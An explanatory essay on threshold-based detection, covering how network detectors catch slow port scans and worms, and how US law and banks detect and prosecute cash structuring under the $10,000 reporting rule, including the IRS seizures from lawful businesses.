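In *A Multi-Resolution Approach for Worm Detection and Containment* (2006), Sekar, Xie and colleagues kept the simple counting rule but proposed running several time windows at once, each with its own threshold. To find infected computers inside a network, which scan for new victims, they counted how many different destinations each computer contacted.

The method relies on the number of new addresses growing differently for worms and uninfected computers. A worm that contacts new addresses at a steady rate reaches ten times as many in ten times the time. An uninfected computer reaches fewer than that, because its bursts of activity end and its user goes back to the same sites. To catch a worm that contacts one new address every ten seconds, a detector with a 20-second window needs a threshold of 2, which loading almost any web page could trigger. With a 500-second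 window, it can use a threshold of 50, which few uninfected computers reach.

Long windows are therefore better at telling honest machines from slow worms, but they let fast worms spread for longer before the alarm. Sekar and colleagues assigned each worm speed to one of the windows by minimising

cost = extra addresses contacted before detection + β × false alarms

where the administrator chooses β, the weight given to a false alarm. A low β favours short windows and quick detection, while a high β moves more of the work to the long ones.

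The detector's thresholds were based on a week of traffic from 1,133 computers in a university department, and the tests used two later days. With windows from 10 to 500 seconds, the detector raised 0.04 alarms per ten seconds on average, or roughly 350 a day. A single 20-second window with a threshold low enough to catch the same worms raised 3.37 alarms per ten seconds on the first day, or about 29,000 in total. More than 65% of the multi-window detector's alarms came from fewer than 2% of the computers, which would make the alarms quicker to investigate.

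Much of the improvement came from looking for longer. A single 200-second window cut the average to 0.17. Combining windows mainly helps by giving the defender the low false-alarm rate of a long window with the speed of a short one. The researchers could not check how many of the remaining alarms were genuine, because the traffic records were anonymous and had no content. The test also covers only worms that are slow for worms, since 500 seconds is under nine minutes, so it tells us little about scans that last for days.

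Sekar and colleagues also tested a milder response than disconnection. Once the detector flags a computer, the network limits how many new destinations it can contact, with a separate limit for each length of time window. The computer can still reach destinations it has contacted since the alarm. In a simulated outbreak among 100,000 computers, 5% of them vulnerable, this limit and a later quarantine kept infections to 10% of the vulnerable computers after 1,000 seconds. Quarantine alone allowed about six times as many. Under this scheme, a false alarm slows an honest user's connection rather than cutting it off.

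### Carrying suspicion forward

Detectors can also avoid a hard reset between windows by keeping their verdict on a source after deleting the evidence. *Slow port scanning detection* (2011) describes a detector that classifies sources as normal, suspicious or scanning at the end of each window. It drops the normal ones and keeps examining the suspicious ones for the next K windows. The detector can therefore classify a source as a scanner if it looks slightly odd in each of several windows, even if no single window contains enough evidence.

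Storing a short list of suspects takes far less space than storing all the traffic, and it means the detector doesn't have to flag or clear a source too early. The detector found normal and slow scans that used the three most common techniques, including scanners that Snort missed. But the test ran on a small local network built for the purpose, so it doesn't show whether the list would stay short among tens of thousands of real visitors.

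Ring and colleagues combined windows with a sequential test. Their system uses flow records, which note who connected to whom, when and how much, but not what was sent. These records take up less space than full traffic and raise fewer privacy concerns. For each source and window, the system summarizes the records, including how many connections went to internal addresses that don't exist. One version feeds these summaries into a sequential test, so evidence adds up across windows. The other uses a classifier trained on labelled examples. On the public dataset CIDDS-001, both versions had better detection rates and fewer false alarms than similar existing methods.

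An older way of ending a record no longer works on modern company networks. A design by Gates and colleagues kept adding to a source's record until the source had been silent for five minutes. E-mail programs and shared drives now synchronise in the background all day, so many machines are never silent that long. The rule therefore rarely resets a record, and the records of ordinary computers keep growing.

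### Looking at the targets

A detector published in 2015 removes the scan's speed from the calculation by examining the computers that receive the probes. Outsiders rarely contact an unused address or an idle machine, so anyone who does so stands out. The detector gives each internal computer the score

W = 1 / (number of different outside sources that contacted it)

A popular server with a thousand visitors scores 0.001, while a machine contacted by a single outsider scores 1. Each outside source then receives the highest score among the computers it contacted, so connecting to popular servers as well doesn't lower its score. The detector flags a source if this score is high and the source has contacted several computers. The method also works for traffic in which it is hard to tell whether a connection succeeded, which Threshold Random Walk handles badly.

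The detector's designers tested it on one day of traffic from a single sensor, with about 5.9 million flow records and 509 outside sources. It flagged ten sources, eight of which were scanning. One of the eight had probed seven addresses over almost eight hours, and network analysts thought it was very probably deliberately avoiding rate-based detectors. The two false alarms came from an advertising network and a time-setting service.

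The designers put the false-positive rate at 0.000034%, but this divides two false alarms by the 5.9 million flow records. The rate is about 0.4% when measured against the 509 sources. The false alarms also make up 20% of all alarms, which is the figure an analyst working through them would notice.

The designers compared three methods on the same traffic. Using all the detectors and a laborious manual search, they identified 36 scans. A simple rate rule found three of them, the new method found 18 and Threshold Random Walk found 19. Together they found 34, with only six found by more than one method. The best result required running the rate rule first and removing the fast scans it found. Those scans had touched so many idle machines that the machines no longer looked idle, which hid some of the quieter scanners.

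A scan's speed is irrelevant only within the period the detector analyses, which was a day in this test. Updating the scores continuously would take a lot of computation, because one new connection can change the scores of many sources and old connections have to be dropped. The designers recommend analysing long, overlapping windows instead. A scan much longer than a window could still leave too little evidence in any one window.

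### Measuring what it costs to stay undetected

Most of these evaluations count how many of the scans already in the data a detector caught. That count is a poor measure of how well the detector works against an attacker who adapts to it. Kang and colleagues proposed also measuring how long an attacker would need to scan the whole network undetected and how many source addresses the attacker would have to control. A detector is better if it makes either number larger.

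The early results of a long scan may be useless by the time it ends, because computers join and leave the network, addresses are reassigned, and administrators install security updates. An attacker looking for machines with a newly announced flaw has to finish before the owners fix it.

The time a scan takes and the number of addresses it uses have to be considered together, because an attacker can often reduce one by increasing the other. If a detector's records expire, an attacker with unlimited time needs only one address. For an attacker with a deadline, the number of addresses needed rises in proportion to the size of the network and the length of the detector's window. Lengthening the window therefore helps even if it never catches a patient scanner, because an impatient one will need more addresses.

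Kang and colleagues also used the measures to test a combination of detectors that discard past evidence in different ways. They calculated that running a window count alongside Threshold Random Walk, and blocking any source that either one flags, would make evasion considerably harder than either detector does alone. These results come from a mathematical model and depend on assumptions about the network and the detectors' settings.

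Defenders can also make the scan less useful. Kang and colleagues analysed a network in which unused addresses and closed ports reply as if they were active. A scanner then can't tell real services from false ones, so even an undetected scan reveals little. This defence doesn't depend on a threshold or on how long the detector keeps records.

Many network operators may be unable to handle the extra false alarms from a second detector. *An Improved Method for Anomaly-Based Network Scan Detection* (Webster, Gratian and colleagues, 2015) reports that organisations rarely use anomaly-based scan detectors on real networks, partly because the detectors have high false-positive rates and partly because their designers have not justified their choice of traffic features and algorithms.

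## Cash deposits kept under the reporting threshold, and the rules made against them

A US bank customer can look up the threshold for reporting cash transactions, whereas a port scanner usually has to guess a detector's threshold. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury require reports on cash transactions, and the Treasury set the level at more than $10,000. The Treasury required only banks to file these reports, although it could have required customers to file them too. For sixteen years, this made it hard to prosecute customers who kept their transactions small enough to avoid a report.

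### What investigators found in the early 1980s

*The Cash Connection*, an October 1984 report by the President's Commission on Organized Crime, found that the government did little to enforce the Act for most of its first decade. Financial institutions filed only 121,000 CTRs in 1979, and the number rose to 535,000 by 1983. By the time of the report, the Treasury had fined just four institutions, and the largest fine was $40,000. CTRs also arrived too late to catch anyone in the act, because a bank had 15 days to file one and the Treasury could take another six to eight weeks or longer to prepare the data for analysis.

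Some launderers bribed bank staff. Officers and employees of the Great American Bank in Florida took a fee for processing cash without filing currency transaction reports (CTRs), and three drug organisations laundered more than $94 million there in about 16 months.

Others kept some of their transactions under the reporting threshold. Luis Pinto, a member of a cocaine ring, often deposited close to $300,000 at a time at People's Liberty Bank in Covington, Kentucky. He usually took the money out as bank drafts or cashier's checks too small to require a report, and he frequently withdrew $10,000 from each of several branches on the same day. The bank never alerted the authorities. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that couriers in Los Angeles changed $9.1 million of drug money into cashier's checks at more than 500 bank branches. Investigators called such couriers "smurfs", after the busy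 cartoon characters.

The commission complained mainly that prosecutors could do nothing about a launderer who complied with the reporting rules unless they could show that he had broken another federal law.

Splitting a cash deposit does not change the regional total, so Florida's total still revealed the laundering. In 1978 the Federal Reserve took in $3.3 billion more in cash from Florida's financial institutions than it paid out to them, up from $921 million in 1974. The other 35 Federal Reserve offices together paid out more than they received. Investigators couldn't identify anyone from this surplus, but they could use it to decide where to look. The Treasury began Operation Greenback in Florida in 1980, and by 1984 the operation had led to 164 arrests and 63 convictions.

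### Adding up one business day

The federal regulation in the eCFR's *Aggregation* dealt with customers like Pinto. It requires a bank to add up a day's cash transactions across all its US branches if it knows that they are by or for the same person. The bank totals cash paid in and cash taken out separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $6,000 withdrawal on the same day don't require a report.

A bank that knew Pinto was behind withdrawals of $10,000 at three branches would therefore have to report $30,000. The rule depends on the bank knowing this. If a customer sends other people or uses several banks, there may be no single bank that can see the total.

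The count also starts again each business day. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, explains that deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count toward the next business day. This prevents customers from using the hours when a bank is closed to avoid the count, but they can still make deposits on either side of the reset. In 1989 the Treasury gave the example of a bank whose business day changes at 2 p.m. and a customer who makes one deposit shortly before 2 p.m. and another shortly after. The two deposits count toward different business days.

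### Making evasion a crime

Before 1986, prosecutors tried to punish structuring under general laws against concealing facts from the government. In 1983, a federal appeals court upheld the use of those laws against a defendant who had used about $185,000 in cash and a variety of names to buy about 21 cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000. Other appeals courts disagreed, some because no law required customers to avoid splitting transactions. Whether structuring was a crime therefore depended on where in the country it happened.

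Congress settled the matter in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, which prohibited people from structuring transactions to evade the reporting requirement and from causing a bank to omit or falsify a report. A Senate report on the bill gave the example of someone who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cashier's checks, at different banks or on different days, to avoid a report. That person would be liable, but someone who made the same purchases for another reason would not. Someone who split $2,000 into four $500 transactions would not be liable either, because even the full amount required no report.

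The Act thus made it illegal to evade the reporting threshold by spreading deposits over a week or across several banks, a tactic that the one-day count could not detect.

Banks wanted to know exactly what structuring was, and the Treasury added a definition to its regulations in 1989. The Office of Regulatory Activities explained to savings institutions in *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines "Structuring"* (1989) that structuring covered transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, if the purpose was to evade the report. In one of the Treasury's examples, a customer deposits $8,000 in cash on each of four days and has the whole $32,000 wired abroad on the fifth. In another, a customer hears that the bank will file a report and asks for some of the cash back.

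The offence covered deposits spread over any number of days, but the Treasury did not make banks search for such patterns. The only routine count was for the CTR, which covered one business day, so the Treasury told banks they did not need separate systems to track cash for longer. If staff or existing computer systems raised a suspicion, the bank was to check its records and tell the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

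### What the customer has to know

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. A week later he returned with a bag of cash, and the casino told him it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round nearby banks. He bought cashier's checks for $9,500, each from a different bank, and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. At some banks he and his wife asked for a check each, but cancelled when staff said the bank would have to file a report.

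A jury found that Ratzlaf knew of the banks' duty to report and had set out to avoid the reports, and the trial court sent him to prison. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The law punished only those who broke it "willfully", and the majority read this to mean that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal.

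The justices disagreed over whether people structure cash for innocent reasons. Justice Ginsburg, for the majority, described a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, because she fears the reports will lead to a tax audit. Other people might fear that burglars or a former spouse would learn about their cash. Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that anyone guilty of structuring already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions, and has chosen to deprive it of information. He predicted that the extra knowledge would be hard or impossible to prove in most cases, and that the decision would reopen the loophole Congress had closed in 1986. The majority thought juries could infer that knowledge from a defendant's conduct, as they did in other reporting cases.

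The early results supported Blackmun. *Structuring*, a section of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, reports that investigators in cases already under way had generally not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law. Prosecutors had to drop many of those cases. Courts also applied the ruling to past convictions, which people began to challenge. Later cases might have gone better, since investigators would have known to collect that evidence, but Congress removed the word "willfully" from the structuring offence, effective September 23, 1994, about eight months after the ruling.

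Prosecutors now have to prove that the defendant structured transactions, knew of the reporting requirement and intended to evade it. John Cronan, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told Congress that the law does not punish people merely for depositing $9,000 (*Testimony of John P. Cronan*, 2018). The law does apply to people with that intent even if they got the money honestly, so Ginsburg's shopkeeper could now be guilty. Seizures from small businesses that had got their money honestly later caused a political dispute.

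The law against structuring lets the government prosecute people for deliberately keeping deposits under the threshold, even if the deposits would otherwise be lawful and investigators never find out where the money came from. Network operators can block a slow scanner, but they have no equivalent law to rely on, because scanning slowly is not an offence in itself.

### The suspicious activity report

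A law against spreading deposits over several days is of little use if nobody looks at more than one day at a time. The duty to report suspicious activity, which has no one-day limit, closed this gap. Since 1996 banks have filed these suspicious activity reports (SARs) with FinCEN. By 2005 the official advice on monitoring was very different from that of 1989. FinCEN told the bank that had asked about deposits on several days that, without systems to identify signs of suspicious activity, it could not be sure of reporting everything the law required. FinCEN set no standard period or pattern for banks to monitor, and left each bank to decide based on its services, locations and customers.

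In the regulators' standard example, from the structuring appendix (*Appendix G*) of the FFIEC examiners' manual, a customer deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. The deposits come to $19,800, but neither day's total exceeds $10,000, so the bank files no CTR. The minimum for a SAR is only $5,000, which the first deposit already exceeds, so filing one depends on whether the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the CTR.

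Under the manual, the bank should not assume structuring from the two deposits alone. It should review the account's history and what else it knows about the customer before deciding whether the activity is suspicious. FinCEN gave deposits of $9,900 on several days as an example of structuring, but it specified that the customer made them to avoid the report. Whether the two deposits are an offence or ordinary business therefore depends on the customer's purpose, which the bank has to infer.

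A longer series of deposits can make it easier to infer that a customer is avoiding the $10,000 reporting threshold. Suppose a shop's cash deposits are spread evenly between $5,000 and $15,000. One deposit in ten will fall between $9,000 and $10,000 by chance, and two in a row will do so one time in a hundred. A bank with thousands of such customers will see many innocent pairs. Six in a row would happen by chance only once in a million, but someone deliberately staying just under the threshold would produce them routinely. Because the threshold is public, people avoiding it tend to make deposits just below it, which gives banks a pattern to look for.

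The calculation assumes that the deposits vary independently, but for some businesses they don't. A florist who takes in about $9,500 every week will innocently make six such deposits in six weeks. Michael Zeldin, a former Justice Department official, said in a 2015 Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News that the best automated systems can compare the florist's deposits with those of similar flower shops to see whether the innocent explanation is plausible. The comparison helps only if the bank has suitable shops to compare, and an unusual but honest florist would still look suspicious.

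Other countries have similar rules. In Australia, banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more, and structuring is a crime there too. *Reporting structuring*, guidance from Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, gives the example of a customer who deposits A$4,000 and A$7,000 on one day. The next day she buys a bank cheque with A$6,500 in cash and deposits another A$9,000. The bank reports her because these sums are hard to reconcile with her known income, which comes mainly from social security. The bank could not have found that mismatch by counting her deposits.

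### Keeping suspicion secret

It is illegal for a bank to tell a customer about a SAR, or even to discuss whether it has filed one. The President's Commission on Organized Crime found in 1984 that some banks warned customers when investigators asked about their accounts, which gave those customers a chance to destroy documents or move money. Others told suspicious customers to take their business elsewhere but never informed the authorities. Privacy law was partly responsible, because a bank that volunteered details from a customer's records risked having to pay damages.

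Secrecy also makes it harder for customers to learn how the system works. A customer can find out what triggers a CTR, but does not know which patterns the bank's software looks for or whether last month's deposits led to a report. The software companies that Reuters contacted would not discuss their settings. However, a bank that spots possible structuring will usually ask the customer to explain the transactions before it decides whether to file a report. This lets honest customers clear up misunderstandings, but it also alerts dishonest ones that the bank has noticed.

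Banks filed more than 500,000 reports of suspected structuring between March 2012 and March 2015, more than for any other kind of suspicious activity. Over the same period, they and other institutions filed between 40 and 45 million currency transaction reports (CTRs), or roughly 80 for every report of structuring. A former federal agent who used to review these documents told Reuters that avoiding a CTR gets more attention than filing one, and that a CTR was unlikely to attract attention unless its subject was already under investigation.

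The banks' reports seldom led to a prosecution for structuring. The Justice Department brought 787 such cases, against 1,126 defendants, between 2009 and 2014. The counts of reports and cases cover different periods, but even allowing for that, banks filed more than a thousand reports for each case. Some of the reports will have helped with other investigations, and the head of the IRS's criminal investigators said that structuring was sometimes the only sign of another crime. The figures don't show how often the reports helped in this way, or how many concerned people who had done nothing wrong.

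### The Hastert case

Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, withdrew $50,000 of his own money in cash 15 times between 2010 and 2012, according to his indictment. After bank staff asked him about these withdrawals in April 2012, he began to withdraw less than $10,000 at a time, and took out about $952,000 in 106 withdrawals.

Hastert's earlier withdrawals were lawful, and a bank's only automatic response was to file CTRs. When he reduced the amounts, he gave investigators evidence of a crime. They asked what the cash was for, and he said he was keeping it because he did not trust banks. Prosecutors said this was a lie, and that he was paying a man to keep quiet about misconduct from decades earlier, when Hastert was a school wrestling coach. He pleaded guilty to structuring in 2015. At his sentencing the next year, he admitted that he had mistreated some of his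 athletes, and the judge gave him 15 months in prison.

By then it was too late to prosecute him for sexual abuse, but he could still be convicted of structuring, a less serious offence.

Hastert's purpose was unusually easy to infer because he changed his behaviour suddenly after bank staff had questioned him. Someone who had kept every withdrawal small from the start would have shown less of a change, so the case is little evidence of how well banks find more careful people.

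### Lower thresholds for some places and transactions

Regulators also added lower thresholds to catch smaller transactions. From August 1990, financial institutions had to keep records of anyone who bought cashier's checks, money orders or similar instruments with between $3,000 and $10,000 in cash. A notice for customers on BankersOnline, a trade website, explained that drug dealers had responded to the $10,000 rule by bringing in smaller amounts more often. The institutions would keep the records themselves, so the rule created a trail for investigators without sending the government millions of extra reports.

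Some customers moved below the new level as well. The FFIEC manual warns that people may buy instruments such as money orders for less than $3,000 to avoid showing identification. A bank that later accepts the money orders for deposit can sometimes find structuring that the sellers missed, because it may notice that the serial numbers run in sequence, that the handwriting is the same, or that the orders come in groups worth less than $3,000 or $10,000.

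The Treasury can also lower the threshold temporarily with a geographic targeting order, which requires certain businesses in a particular area to report smaller transactions. In August 1996 it issued such an order to twelve licensed money transmitters in the New York area, which together had about 1,600 agents. They had to report cash remittances to Colombia of $750 or more and identify the senders. Treasury officials later said that the transmitters' business with Colombia had fallen by about 30%, while customs officers were seizing much more cash on its way out of the country.

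This is fairly good evidence that drug money had been passing through the transmitters, since ordinary families had little reason to stop sending money home. It is weaker evidence that laundering fell. The increase in seizures suggests that some of the money moved to couriers and cargo, where it was bulky and customs officers could find it. Some honest senders may also have stopped because they did not want to give their names, and there is no way to observe what would have happened in those months without the order.

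The law on structuring did not cover these orders until 2001, when the USA PATRIOT Act made it a crime to split transactions to stay under their temporary thresholds.

More recent orders show how hard it is to choose a lower threshold. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money services businesses, such as currency exchanges and cheque cashers, to report cash transactions above $200 in 30 postal districts near the Mexican border in California and Texas. Many ordinary customers cash pay cheques for more than that. Businesses sued, and federal judges in both states blocked enforcement against some of them. When FinCEN renewed the order that September, it raised the threshold to $1,000. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes a further order covering cash transactions from $1,000 through $10,000 at certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico.

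Lowering the threshold from $10,000 to $1,000 forces someone avoiding reports to make about ten times as many transactions. Each extra visit takes time and gives staff another chance to notice. But the orders also require reports on far more honest customers, and offenders can travel to a district where they don't apply.

### When the monitoring did not run

In some of the largest known failures, banks did not apply rules that would have caught much of the activity. How cleverly anyone split their deposits made little difference.

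Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced deposit machines in 2012 that counted cash and credited it to an account immediately. A single deposit could be as large as A$20,000, twice the reporting threshold. In late 2012 the bank updated the machines' software and introduced a new transaction code, but did not add the code to the system that generated threshold reports. Over almost three years the bank failed to file 53,506 reports on time, covering about 95% of the reportable transactions at the machines and deposits worth about A$625 million. AUSTRAC took the bank to court in 2017, and in 2018 the bank agreed to pay a penalty of A$700 million.

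Each of those deposits was large enough to require a report, so the depositors had not evaded the threshold. The bank also admitted that its software for finding suspicious patterns had not worked as intended on 778,370 accounts, for up to three years. The check on single transactions and the longer-term monitoring had failed at the same time. A bank that reviews only the alerts it receives may not notice such a fault, because a lack of alerts can also mean that there was nothing suspicious to detect.

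TD Bank's monitoring in the United States failed because the bank chose to leave out domestic electronic transfers between accounts, most cheques and several other kinds of transaction. As a result, its automated system did not examine 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Prosecutors found that the bank had kept its spending on monitoring down while its business and its risks grew. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and regulators.

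Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts. One of them brought in over $470 million, much of it in cash deposits far above the reporting threshold, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The bank filed currency transaction reports on many of these deposits, but in more than 500 of the reports it did not name the man making the deposits. An investigator who searched for his name would not have found those transactions, even though the bank had added up the cash correctly.

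A better rule for detecting patterns over several days would have made no difference to most of the bank's transactions, because the bank applied no rules to them. Most of the unmonitored $18.3 trillion was probably ordinary business, so the figure is not an estimate of how much crime the bank missed.

### Whether $10,000 still stands

The regulation still set the threshold at $10,000 in August 2026. Prices have risen roughly eightfold since the early 1970s, so the rule now covers much smaller sums in real terms and many more ordinary transactions.

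The Treasury is considering a higher threshold, which would reduce the number of CTRs but also change what counts as evidence of structuring. If the threshold rose to $30,000, for example, a customer would have no reason to keep deposits just below $10,000, and banks would have to look for clusters of deposits just below $30,000 instead. Larger sums could also pass without a CTR, so banks would depend more on their own judgement of which customers to report.

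## What watching for small deposits cost honest customers

Many shops and restaurants, like the florist who takes in about $9,500 every week, deposit sums just under $10,000 for ordinary reasons. A shop whose insurer covers no more than $10,000 in cash has good reason to deposit its takings before they reach that sum. Insurers and lawmakers both like round numbers, so an insurance limit can easily match the legal threshold.

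Between 2012 and 2014, the IRS, the US tax agency, seized money in hundreds of structuring cases, mainly because of the pattern of the deposits.

### What the auditors found

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, later examined these seizures in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). Its auditors drew a random sample of 306 investigations from 431 in which the IRS had used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting anyone. They dropped five that did not fit and could not establish the source of the money in another 23. In 252 of the remaining 278 cases, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from a crime or had been used in one. The other 26 involved offences such as drug dealing, fraud and illegal gambling.

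The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the owner's only apparent offence was structuring, and the government kept $17.1 million, or about $74,000 per case. Most of the people affected ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

The 91% may be somewhat too high, because investigators who stop early find fewer crimes. Some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures, in which the government took the money soon after spotting the pattern, negotiated a settlement and moved on. Only five of the 301 cases showed any sign of a civil tax audit, although 39 owners told agents they had wanted to keep their finances from the government. Some of those owners may well have been hiding income.

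### The evidence behind the seizures

The auditors obtained the warrant applications or similar documents for 235 cases. In 89% of them, the IRS listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and in 86% it listed transactions on consecutive days. Because these percentages cover only seized accounts, we can't use them to judge how suspicious the pattern is without knowing how many honest accounts look the same.

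In 29% of the cases, however, the customer had also made transactions above $10,000, which someone determined to avoid reports would be unlikely to do. In 37%, the bank had added up several same-day transactions and filed a CTR anyway, so the government already had a record of some of the cash.

Structuring requires an intent to evade the report, but the agents mostly investigated intent after taking the money. Of the 229 owner interviews the auditors could read, 210 took place after the seizure. Only six of the 235 sets of documents drew on an earlier interview with the owner. The IRS said it often seized the money first so that the owner could not move it.

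In 141 of the 229 interviews (62%), the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping transactions under $10,000 on purpose. The pattern was therefore fairly good evidence of deliberate avoidance, at least in cases investigators had already selected, but poor evidence of any other crime.

The auditors counted 54 other owners who gave reasonable explanations that agents could have checked, such as an insurance limit or the need to withdraw cash to buy stock. They found that agents had considered or verified only 11 of these explanations. Another 30 owners gave reasons that were harder to check, including advice from bank staff and a fear of carrying too much cash.

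An owner's explanation sometimes had little effect on the outcome. A car dealership said that depositing less than $10,000 at a time was its regular business practice. The government seized about $262,000 and returned none of it, but agreed not to prosecute. In another case from the same IRS field office, there was evidence that a gun dealer had structured $940,000 to avoid a tax audit. The government seized $500,000 and gave back $450,000. The auditors concluded that results depended largely on how much risk an owner would take in fighting the case, given the legal costs and the possibility of prosecution.

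State, local and other federal agencies that helped with an investigation could ask for a share of the forfeited money. By September 2015 they had received approval for $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases since fiscal year 2012. This gave them a financial reason to favour seizures, whether or not it influenced which cases they chose.

### New limits on seizures

In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances and with a senior official's approval. The number of investigations with civil seizures had already fallen from 241 in 2012 to 171 in fiscal year 2014. It then fell to 22 in fiscal year 2015.

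The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015. Before filing criminal charges, prosecutors could generally seize structured money only if they had probable cause to link it to some other unlawful activity. Without that link, they needed a US attorney or the head of the department's money-laundering section to personally decide that the seizure served a compelling law enforcement interest.

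Agencies can reverse policies like these, so members of Congress from both parties sought a law. They reintroduced a bill in April 2017, days after the auditors published their findings, and Congress included the bill's limits in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize structured money only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. An owner can ask for a prompt court hearing, and the IRS must return the money unless the court finds probable cause for both the structuring and the link to another crime. Structuring lawfully earned money is still an offence, and the limits apply only to the IRS.

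### The Justice Department's defence

In its reply to the auditors, the IRS said it had never broken the law. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes the head of its criminal investigators, Richard Weber, as pointing out that the law does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money. The auditors accepted that the law allowed the seizures but objected that the IRS's own stated aim for the programme was to disrupt criminal enterprises.

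Cronan gave a fuller defence in his 2018 testimony to Congress, saying that structuring deprives investigators of information they need and that terrorists and international criminals often use it to hide money. He also stressed that a judge had to find probable cause for a seizure, the same standard as for an arrest, including probable cause to believe that the owner intended to evade the report. The government then had to show in court that structuring had more likely than not occurred.

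The auditors' findings suggest that these safeguards offered less protection in practice. The judges who issued the warrants seldom had the owner's explanation of the deposits. In the 252 cases involving lawful money, only one owner pursued the forfeiture case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. Courts therefore almost never tested whether the government could prove intent.

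Cronan also reported on 256 petitions from people who wanted their money back after court forfeiture cases. The department granted 41 and returned $1.9 million, but denied 215 and kept $22.2 million. The reasons for denial included convictions, other crimes such as fraud and drug offences, and further structuring after the forfeiture. These results support the suspicion that some of the owners had done things wrong that the auditors could not see.

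They do not show how many, because Cronan gave no figures for each reason. The rules for petitions also favoured the government. Officials had to presume that the forfeiture was valid. People who had structured their own money did not count as innocent owners, so they could only ask for leniency. A denied petition is therefore weak evidence of any crime beyond structuring.

### How much of the data investigators use

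Investigators never open most of the 20 million or so CTRs that US institutions file each year. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a Government Accountability Office audit, found that law enforcement agencies had used the main government portal to access about 9 million of the 167 million filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, or 5.4%, a figure members of Congress later cited. Some agencies also search copies on their own systems, but in 2023 agencies accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports through the portal and those systems combined.

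The access figures are imprecise. An investigator can download thousands of reports at once without reading them, or read a summary on the search page without creating a record of access. Older reports have also had more time to become useful, although investigators had accessed only 7.6% of the 2014 reports after nine years.

Banks file especially many CTRs on the kinds of business that the IRS seizures affected. Among reports that named an industry, food shops, restaurants and petrol stations appeared most often. Investigators accessed between 1.5% and 1.8% of the reports on these businesses in 2023, compared with 2.3% of all CTRs. They accessed nearly 10% of recent reports filed by money services businesses.

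Banks can exempt some regular business customers from CTRs, but many small shops do not qualify. Larger banks told GAO that exemptions often take more time and carry more legal risk than filing the reports. Filing costs about $3.40 per report based on FinCEN's estimates, while several banks and credit unions put the cost at $10 to $81.

Structuring reports probably get more use. Institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year from 2019 to 2023, and investigators used the portal to open SARs on structuring more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022. These numbers don't show what share of the reports were used, because one report can list several instances and several investigators can open the same report.

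A report that nobody opens can still be useful, because investigators mostly use CTRs as a database for looking up people they already suspect. They need a large number on file to find a few. About 91% of the agencies GAO surveyed called the reports important. Many officials added that the reporting rule pushes criminals into structuring, which banks can then notice. But the survey found that 64% of agencies could have worked about as efficiently with SARs on other kinds of suspicious activity instead of CTRs.

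The threshold can also make honest people look suspicious. Bank staff told GAO that some customers who are uneasy about giving personal details cancel a large transaction or split it up when they learn about the form. The bank may then have to report them for structuring. Doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have reduced CTRs by 65% in 2023, and many of these customers would not have needed the form. However, about three-quarters of the agencies thought a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime.

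### When deposits near the threshold call for a report

In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators stated in guidance that a series of transactions near $10,000 by the same person does not require a SAR unless the bank has some reason to suspect evasion. The amounts of the florist's deposits alone would not require one.

A customer's reaction to the form is often better evidence than the amount deposited. Investigators had interviewed bank employees in 40% of the seizure cases with documents. Those employees might remember a customer taking back some of the cash after hearing that the bank would file a report. A shopkeeper who makes small deposits because of an insurance limit has no reason to do that.

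The guidance also relaxed two expectations that had increased the number of reports. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and banks came to believe that they had to review a customer again after every SAR. A business whose deposits looked the same each quarter for the same innocent reason could be reported repeatedly. Banks may now rely on their ordinary monitoring instead. They also do not have to record why they decided against filing. This removes a reason to file just to be safe, but auditors may find it harder to check those decisions later.

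The guidance did not change the law, and banks must still have programmes that can detect structuring. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, John Hurley, a senior Treasury official, called the time and money spent reporting structuring data about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would let banks concentrate their anti-money-laundering work on higher-risk customers and activities. Banks might then scrutinize ordinary shops less, but the consultancy K2 Integrity notes that the proposal does not change the requirements for SARs or CTRs. The 2025 guidance would therefore still determine when deposits near the threshold require a report.

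### Flags that prompt a review and flags that trigger a penalty

A detector that flags people for staying under a threshold can be useful even if most of them have done nothing else wrong. A bank analyst who gets the flag can look at the customer's history, compare the business with similar ones and drop the matter. The honest customer may never know, and the mistake wastes an hour or so of the analyst's time. But when the IRS treated much the same pattern as enough to justify a seizure, a mistake could cost a small business tens of thousands of dollars.

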